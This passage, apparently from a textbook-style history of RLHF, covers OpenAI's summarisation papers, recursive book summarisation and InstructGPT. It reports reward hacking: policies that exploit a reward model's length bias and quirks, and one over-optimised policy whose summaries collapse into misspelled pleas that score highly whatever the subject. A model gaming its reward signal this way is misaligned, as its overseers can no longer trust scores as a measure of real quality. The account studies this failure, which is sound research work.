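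Online collection made these checks harder. The system sent out questions as the policy trained and typically needed answers within about 30 minutes. It retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during a run, each time on all the labels collected so far, and paused policy training whenever labels fell behind schedule. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers might already have influenced the reward model. A drop in label quality often went unnoticed until the run had ended, and a bug in any one part stopped the whole system.

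Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that feedback must continue while the policy learns, and Ziegler's summarisation results gave weaker support for the same conclusion. A model trained on labels of the changing policy's output beat one trained on the same number of labels of GPT-2's original output about 65 per cent of the time. Collecting labels during training made no difference on the style tasks, which the researchers suggested might be because those tasks needed so little data.

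For future work, the researchers proposed collecting labels in batches. Labellers would judge a large set of texts without time pressure, the reward model would train on their answers and then stay fixed while the policy trained, and the new policy would generate the next set of texts. A fixed reward model had been easy to exploit in the Atari games, but those policies had no KL penalty to keep them near behaviour that people had judged. The researchers also suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, because two people who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are real. When they returned to summarisation in 2020, in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they still asked for comparisons but showed labellers two summaries at a time instead of four.

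## Why did summarisation succeed in 2020 after the mixed result of 2019?

The 2019 summariser copied because its labellers rewarded copying, so more training on the same kind of label would only have made it better at copying. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the basic method but changed nearly everything else. Six of the nine researchers had also worked on the 2019 paper.

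| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of labels | During training, with answers due in about 30 minutes | In large batches between training runs |
| Labellers | Freelancers managed by Scale AI | Freelancers whom the researchers trained and supervised |
| Question | Which of four texts is best? | Which of two summaries is better? |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
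| Starting point of the main policies | Untuned GPT-2 | A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news articles | Filtered Reddit posts |

### Teaching the labellers

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early labellers before writing instructions for a larger group. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

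The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with capturing the essence of the post, then clarity, then accuracy. Labellers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. The researchers wanted this step to expose ambiguities, which are hard to notice after reading the post. It probably also made labellers less likely to use the 2019 shortcut of picking whichever summary copied from the source, since they had to read both summaries before they could compare them with the post.

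In 2020, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on summaries from the smaller supervised model, and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. In 2019, researchers had agreed with freelancers much less often than with each other.

The researchers' stated goal was to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". High agreement shows that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard, but not that other readers would share it.

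The labels were still noisy, with labellers agreeing with each other 72 per cent of the time over the whole training set. A majority vote of three labellers would have been more reliable, but the team usually bought one label per pair to cover more pairs. Leaving out low-confidence answers, or the work of labellers who often disagreed with others, didn't improve the reward model. Careless mistakes seem to have done much less harm than the labellers' shared preference for copying did in 2019.

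### Which change made the difference?

Stiennon and colleagues changed all these things at once, so their results can't show how much each one contributed. There is separate evidence for the effects of some of the changes.

The 2020 team tested the separate value network directly. Like the second network in A2C, it estimates how much reward to expect, here from a partly written summary. In 2019 the value network shared its parameters with the policy, so correcting a poor estimate could damage the policy's language early in training. In 2020 it had its own parameters, starting from a copy of the reward model. The policy then reached a clearly higher reward, but this used more memory. The team measured the improvement with the reward model's score and didn't have people judge the summaries in this test.

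Ziegler and colleagues had already reduced copying by starting from a supervised model, but their labellers still preferred summaries from the model that copied more. A supervised start would therefore not have been enough unless what labellers rewarded also changed.

The only direct comparison, from 2019, had favoured collecting labels during training rather than in batches. If batches helped in 2020, it was probably because they gave the researchers time to check the labellers' work. Unlike the 2019 batches, the 2020 batches covered several generations of policies. The last batch added about 17,600 comparisons, nearly half of them between summaries from two policies trained on the previous reward model, so labellers could correct at least some of that model's errors.

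The filter cut about 3 million Reddit posts to 123,169. It removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to understand, and posts whose summaries had fewer than 24 or more than 48 tokens. Very short summaries were usually poor. Filtering made the human references harder to beat, so win rates against them are not directly comparable between 2019 and 2020. The best 2020 model's summaries were more successful than those of the 2019 model that copied text, even though they beat the references far less often, about 70 per cent of the time.

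The labellers are the most likely main cause of the improvement, because the 2019 policy had already learned to give its labellers what they wanted. Training the 2020 models on labels like those from 2019 would have tested this, but nobody did it.

### How good were the summaries?

Labellers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better still. The supervised model had learned to imitate the references, so even a perfect imitation would be expected to win only about half the time. This limit did not apply to the models trained on feedback.

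In one post, a woman with two jobs had no shifts that week because she had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other. The larger supervised model wrote that she had been "scheduled for the wrong week", and its summary scored 3 out of 7. The feedback model of the same size got the facts right and scored 5, while the human reference scored 6. Across the evaluation, labellers gave the larger feedback model's summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the references and 20 per cent for the supervised model. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

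Longer summaries can cover more, and the policies had learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To separate length from quality, the researchers fitted a formula to the labellers' choices. It used only which two models had written the summaries and how their lengths compared. It can be written as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_1 - a_2 + c\,\log\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_2}$$

Here $P$ is the chance that a labeller prefers the first summary, $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure the quality of the two models, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the summaries, and $c$ measures how much labellers favour length. For summaries of equal length, the last term is zero, which leaves the Bradley-Terry formula. With this correction, the larger model still beat the references about 65 per cent of the time, about 5 points less than without it. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised model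 of the same size.

The model also no longer relied on copying. The researchers measured the share of adjacent word pairs in a summary that appeared in the same order in the post. It was 46 per cent for the larger feedback model, 49 per cent for its supervised counterpart and 61 per cent for the pretrained model.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the procedure with open models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, training each size four times with different random numbers. Larger models again won more often against the reference summaries, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The 2020 result was therefore probably not a lucky run. But they used OpenAI's labels and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judge the summaries, so their work tests the training procedure and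 not how OpenAI collected its labels.

### From Reddit to the news

About two thirds of the filtered posts asked for or discussed relationship advice. To see whether the models had learned anything more general, Stiennon and colleagues had them summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
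|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7-billion model trained to imitate news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7-billion model trained on Reddit feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion pretrained model | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7-billion model trained to imitate Reddit references | 127 | 4.41 |

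When summarising news, the model trained on human feedback nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, although its summaries were little more than half as long. A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries did slightly worse on news than one with no fine-tuning. Training on the labellers' feedback therefore carried over to new material better than training on Reddit users' examples.

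As in 2019, labellers ranked the article's first three sentences highest. This time the researchers investigated why, examining 143 comparisons between these openings and the references. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the opening at least 3 points higher. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that the article did not. The references had begun as bullet-point highlights on the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged reasonably. Some of the 2019 labellers' preference for opening sentences may have been reasonable too, at least for news.

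The researchers chose Reddit posts for training largely because copying the opening of an article works so well for news. Labellers rated copied openings of Reddit posts poorly, so the 2020 success came on a task where copying did poorly.

### What had the reward model learned?

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, so the eightfold increase from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over 3 points. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model came close to the accuracy of a single labeller. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5 per cent of the time, while labellers agreed with each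 other 66.9 per cent of the time.

The researchers then built pairs of summaries in which one was clearly better. In one set, they made the worse summary by swapping people's roles, so that the person who did something became the person it happened to. The larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97 per cent of the time. Such a swap would hardly change a ROUGE score, since the words stay nearly the same.

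The models judged some other pairs oddly. In about 42 per cent of cases, the larger model scored a post's title higher when it appeared twice in a row than when it appeared once. The smaller model usually gave a higher score to a summary that ended with "What should I do?", even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Many of the training posts ask for advice, so the model had presumably learned to treat the phrase as a sign of a good summary.

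The most consequential fault was a bias towards length. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers and the reward model then judged the results. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model favoured the improved version 89 per cent of the time, as people did. When the edit made it shorter, people favoured it 76 per cent of the time and the reward model only 66 per cent. (The main text of the paper puts the last figure at 63.)

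Part of this bias came from the labels. Huang and colleagues found that the median preferred summary in the released data had 32 tokens and the median rejected one 30. But the reward model exaggerated the bias. Between two summaries by the larger supervised model, labellers chose the longer one 57 per cent of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60 per cent of the time. The difference is small in any one comparison, but a policy that trains on a million summaries can exploit it consistently. The 48-token cap limited the effect here. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a later paper on length bias, also found that length strongly affected the reward a policy earned on this task.

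### Optimising past the peak

The reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained, as in the frozen-model Atari experiments, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. To find out how far a policy could safely move from the supervised model, they trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, each with a different penalty weight, $\beta$. The policy moved 3.8 nats at a weight of 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19 at 0.05. The most extreme policy moved about 250 nats.

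For each policy, they then compared the share of its summaries that labellers preferred to the references with the share the reward model predicted they would prefer. With light optimisation, both shares rose. With more, the predicted share kept rising while the actual share levelled off and then fell, so the two eventually became anti-correlated.

At 250 nats, each token of a 48-token summary is on average about 180 times more likely under the policy than under the supervised model. At 18 nats, where the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended, the factor is about 1.5. Readers could still tell roughly what each post was about from the summaries written at 250 nats, but the policy had converged on a style that earned a high score whatever the subject. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a job and a roommate's rent all included phrases such as "despite tried reasonable compromise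 offer???", and most of its summaries ended in a misspelled plea for help.

The researchers also optimised without any reinforcement learning, by drawing $N$ summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest score. The distance this moves the output can be calculated exactly. Let $u$ be the share of the supervised model's summaries that score below a given summary. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws its density is $N u^{N-1}$, so

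$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the best of 64 summaries gives a distribution 3.2 nats from the supervised model, and choosing the best of 2,048 gives one only 6.6 nats away. At the same average reward, people found summaries chosen this way about as good as those from PPO, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model. The same distance in nats therefore doesn't indicate the same risk of over-optimisation for both methods.

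This technique also allowed a fair comparison between the reward models and ROUGE. When the researchers picked summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they used any of the reward models. The learned reward was therefore a better target than the automatic score it replaced, but optimising it too far also made summaries worse. The researchers could find that point only by asking people to judge the summaries again. Later work systematically measured how quality changed with further optimisation and fitted laws to the resulting curves.

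### The comparison that nobody could afford

The reinforcement learning run for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and the researchers spent a good deal of time keeping their quality high. In 2017, five hours of judging had been enough to train a policy for an Atari game.

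The experiment shows that human feedback greatly improved the summaries, but not that comparing summaries was the best use of the labellers' time. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the feedback models also learned from carefully supervised paid work. A fair test would have paid the same labellers to spend the same hours writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said it would have been prohibitively expensive.

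Wu, Ouyang and colleagues ran a version of the missing test at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise passages from novels, typically around 600 tokens long. The same trained labellers wrote example summaries and compared summaries. A model trained on 5,000 examples and then on 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 examples. A model trained on 10,000 examples and then on 10,000 comparisons did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 examples.

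The winning combination also required less labelling time. Reading a passage and writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, while a comparison took 1.8 minutes because labellers usually compared three summaries after a single reading. At those rates, the combination required roughly 1,400 hours of work and the 20,000 examples roughly 2,200. This is good evidence that comparisons add something that further examples don't, once the model is competent. However, it comes from one model size and a different kind of text, so it doesn't show how much of the 2020 advantage good examples would have removed.

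### Summarising books in parts

Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in tasks that people can't easily judge. It took a labeller over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as an ordinary labelling task. Their solution was a simple form of the recursive scheme that Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018, in which models help people judge other models:

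1. A program cuts the book into short passages, about 200 on average.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining.

The same model did every step. It was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, with either 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. Labellers wrote examples for it to imitate and then compared its outputs, much as in the Reddit project. They never had to read the book, since each task showed them only a passage or a set of lower-level summaries. To deal with the length problem, labellers were also told to consider how well each summary used its space. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

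For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries. Just over 5 per cent of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were rated far below the human ones. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation for the large model and helped the small one less.

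Many of the summaries read like lists of events, and the models often confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. Cutting up the text caused some errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

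More training at the higher levels did not turn the summaries from lists into stories, although it should have helped. A model trained only on the opening part of each book, up to the first round of combining, did as well as models trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop, but they found that labellers agreed less often when working from incoherent summaries, which made the labels least reliable for the hardest tasks.

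The labellers also could not catch an error from a lower level. Someone who compared two summaries of a chapter had to treat the supposed marriage proposal as fact, and would mark down a summary that left it out. Wu and colleagues wanted to let labellers and models go back to the book when something looked wrong, but decided against it because the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and the labellers' task would have been harder.

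## How did human feedback turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions?

The labellers on the summarisation projects always knew what the model was supposed to do. But customers of OpenAI's API, through which outside developers used GPT-3, wanted stories, advertisements, shopping lists, explanations of code and much else. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the 2020 method to the wide range of requests these customers typed, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

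GPT-3 was poor at following instructions because it had learned only to continue text. OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives the example of a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT answered that people had gone to the moon and sent back pictures. Users could get better results from GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which puts some worked examples before the real question, but they had to find effective examples.

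### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train a model on customers' instructions, but GPT-3's users didn't often write instructions. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several example questions and answers, and some were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API.

OpenAI trained an early model on labellers' answers and released it for testing in January 2021. Customers typed instructions into it through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their later prompts from the Playground. They removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per user and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. They tested the models only on prompts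 from customers who had contributed none to the training data.

About 46 per cent of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal. Another 12 per cent were open questions, 11 per cent asked for ideas, and only 4 per cent asked for a summary. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

The researchers divided the prompts into three training sets:

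| Training set | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The roughly 13,000 demonstrations contain fewer than 13,000 distinct instructions, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers made multiple training examples from it by changing which pairs appeared in the prompt.

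### Training on demonstrations

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate the labellers' answers in 16 passes through the data. After one pass it was overfitting, becoming worse at predicting answers it had not seen, but the researchers continued because further passes still raised both the reward model's score and people's ratings.

They also used the reward model's score to choose the final version of this supervised model, so labellers' comparisons had a small influence even on the model that represents training on demonstrations alone.

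Reinforcement learning started from a slightly different supervised model, trained for only two passes through the demonstrations. Text from GPT-3's original pretraining made up 10 per cent of its training data.

### From a ranking to a reward

For the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains a comparison for every pair:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

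Ranking four answers to a prompt gives 6 comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,207 prompts with ranked answers would therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

These comparisons are not independent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison between A and C adds no information. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a complete ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry.

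At first the researchers shuffled all the comparisons and treated each as a separate training example. The reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because one answer could appear in eight comparisons and so affect eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt in a single batch element, so that they all contributed to the same update. This also saved computation, since the network had to process each answer only once.

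The loss for the reward model $r_\theta$ is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the higher-ranked answer, $y_l$ is the lower-ranked one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The division averages over the pairs, so a prompt with nine answers doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four.

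Suppose a labeller ranks four answers from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and 0. Three pairs have a score gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31 each, two have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13 each, and the last has no gap and a loss of 0.69. The average loss is about 0.31. The bottom two answers add the most to it because the model scores them equally, although the labeller ranked one above the other.

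Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A larger reward model could predict the rankings slightly better, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning would have needed much more compute. Because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, the researchers shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

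### The full objective

In the third stage, the policy received a customer's prompt, wrote an answer and got a score from the reward model. PPO then adjusted the policy. Over the whole run it wrote about 256,000 answers, or roughly eight for each prompt. The objective was to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

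The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty from the earlier papers, with the supervised model $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ as the reference model. Since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the penalty splits into a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

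The policy therefore receives a penalty for each token, although the reward model's score comes only at the end. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, was 0.02. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the supervised model gave it 0.1, the deduction is $0.02 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.03$. For a hundred such tokens, the deductions would total about 3.2 points. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with a weight of 2. The best weights were around 0.01 to 0.02.

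The last term, which was new, also trained the policy to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data during reinforcement learning. The researchers added it to keep the model from losing abilities that customers' prompts rarely used. They gave it a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated, which doubled the training time. They called the models trained with this term PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to them.

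Ouyang and colleagues could have repeated the ranking and reinforcement learning stages indefinitely, using each new policy to produce answers to rank, but most of the ranked answers came from supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO.

### What did labellers prefer?

On prompts from new customers, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time (±3 points). They preferred it 71 per cent of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Two of the researchers had competed to find that prompt, each spending an hour experimenting with GPT-3. The winning prompt was the one whose answers scored highest with the reward model.

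These test prompts favored InstructGPT because customers had written them for a model that already followed instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, such as the opening of a story or an unfinished list, and got much the same results.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on customers' prompts. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short reaction to the paper, described this as equal performance with about a hundredth of the parameters. That is true of these preferences, but not of everything the models could do. The small InstructGPT was better at following instructions but still had much less knowledge. On HellaSwag, a test that asks which ending best fits a short passage, it chose correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the large GPT-3.

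InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instructions that its training had hardly covered. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more writing exercises in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked in Swedish, InstructGPT also wrote the story, but mostly in English. It also answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

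InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises, and that the excessive caution came from their instruction to labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model had correctly learned the labellers' habit of rewarding caution.

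### How much did the comparisons add?

Training on demonstrations had already improved GPT-3 considerably. Labellers ranked the models trained with PPO highest, followed by the supervised model, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73 per cent of the time, so reinforcement learning from labellers' rankings produced a further large gain.

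It is less clear that the kind of feedback caused this gain. The supervised model was trained on only 1,430 prompts from customers, while the reward model was trained on more than 26,000 and the policy on 31,000. InstructGPT's training therefore included far more information about what customers wanted. As with the 2020 summaries, in a fair test labellers would have spent the hours they gave to comparisons on writing more demonstrations. Comparisons had beaten demonstrations in a version of that test on book passages, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't run one for general instructions. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* called for work to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data.

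The charts in OpenAI's announcement also show that the comparisons did not improve every kind of behaviour. Except for toxicity, higher is better in every row but the first:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
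| Toxicity score | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The first row covers closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. The paper itself reports that InstructGPT invented facts 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent, and describes this as halving the rate. But whether we use the table's figure for InstructGPT or the paper's, the model trained only on demonstrations invented facts less than half as often as InstructGPT did. Demonstrations also produced almost all of the improvement in toxicity.

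One possible reason is that the answers labellers wrote to their own prompts were short, averaging only 38 tokens, and a model that has learned to write short answers has less room to invent anything. Another is that labellers ranking the training answers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, so they could rank a full answer with one invented detail above a brief, accurate one. The researchers tested neither explanation.

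### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, for example about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the introduction to their paper, Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though in the results section they call the improvement small but significant. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they claim only that it did so "more often". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. These results come from human ratings, because TruthfulQA's creators had pointed out that their automatic scoring exaggerated the gains.

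To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and used a program to score how toxic the completions were. When the prompt also asked for a polite and respectful completion, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two large models scored almost the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285. InstructGPT's improved ability to follow instructions, including harmful ones, explains these results better than a learned tendency to avoid toxic text would.

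To measure social bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model's entropy on a pair is 1 bit if it gives both sentences the same probability, and 0 if it gives all the probability to one. On pairs like this, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On a second set of pairs, with a wider range of stereotypes, an instruction to be respectful made InstructGPT more certain than GPT-3, with an entropy of 0.243 compared with 0.362.

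By this measure InstructGPT was at least as biased as GPT-3, but the measure is crude. It counts a model as biased whenever the model gives one sentence a much higher probability than the other, even if the more probable sentence goes against the stereotype. The researchers found no clear pattern and thought that InstructGPT might assign higher probabilities to its answers in general.

### The alignment tax

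Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning ability lost in making a model behave as people want. They worried that it gave developers who cared about the lost ability a reason to use the unaligned model instead.

The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models performed when given no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require some arithmetic.

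| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (overlap with correct answer) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (overlap with correct answer) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The pretraining term recovered about four fifths of the performance lost on SQuAD and two thirds of that lost on translation. On HellaSwag it raised InstructGPT's score above GPT-3's, but on DROP it recovered very little. It worked much better when the prompt contained worked examples. With them, InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP, compared with GPT-3's 35.3, and matched GPT-3 on SQuAD.

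Most of the loss on DROP had already occurred in the supervised model, before any reinforcement learning, so the alignment tax came from RLHF as a whole and not only from its reinforcement learning stage. Some abilities improved. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, InstructGPT was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3.

The researchers tried a simpler remedy, strengthening the KL penalty that already holds the policy close to an earlier model. They tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even with the penalty at a hundred times its usual weight, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term directly protects how the model handles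 other kinds of text.

Ouyang and colleagues warned that the pretraining term could also bring back bad behaviour found in the pretraining data. This may have happened in their smallest models, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO alone was more truthful than GPT-3, but the version that added the pretraining term was not.

Later researchers have found similar losses in performance with other methods. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on human-alignment data causes a "severe alignment tax" on unrelated tests, although the researchers were proposing a replacement for that method and so had an interest in showing its faults. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), a setting controls how strongly the alignment training affects the model. As it rose from 0 to 2, one model's score on school mathematics problems fell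 from 82 to 66, while another's fell only from 57 to 55. Both became more truthful on TruthfulQA. The size of the loss evidently depends on the model and the task, so the InstructGPT figures are not a general estimate of it.

### Would public datasets have done as well?

Other researchers were teaching models to follow instructions without collecting new human judgements. In instruction tuning, they add a written instruction to each example in many existing public datasets, such as collections of questions with answers or reviews with ratings. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the correct outputs. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are collections of this kind, and training on them improves a model's results on types of task they don't include.

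Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 collections, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, the two models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. The FLAN model won 30 per cent of comparisons against the supervised model trained on labellers' demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27 per cent. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and the T0 model 79 per cent.

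The comparison with the supervised model is more informative because all three models had learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning can't explain the difference. About 13,000 demonstrations suited to the customers' requests improved the model more than a million examples of other tasks did. Public datasets tend to contain tasks with answers that a program can check, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18 per cent of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

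The test favoured OpenAI's data, because the prompts came from the same source as its training prompts and its own labellers judged the answers. The researchers also used the InstructGPT reward model to pick the best version of FLAN and T0, which should have helped those models on this test. The result supports the claim that these public collections were a poor match for what OpenAI's customers wanted in 2021. It doesn't show that instruction tuning is worse in general. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the best model for following instructions would learn from both kinds of data.

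### A small cost next to pretraining

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer doing $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Training the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took 60, so the two stages together used about 1.8 per cent as much computation as pretraining. These figures leave out experimental runs and the labellers' wages, but the researchers said that the total cost, including both, was a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

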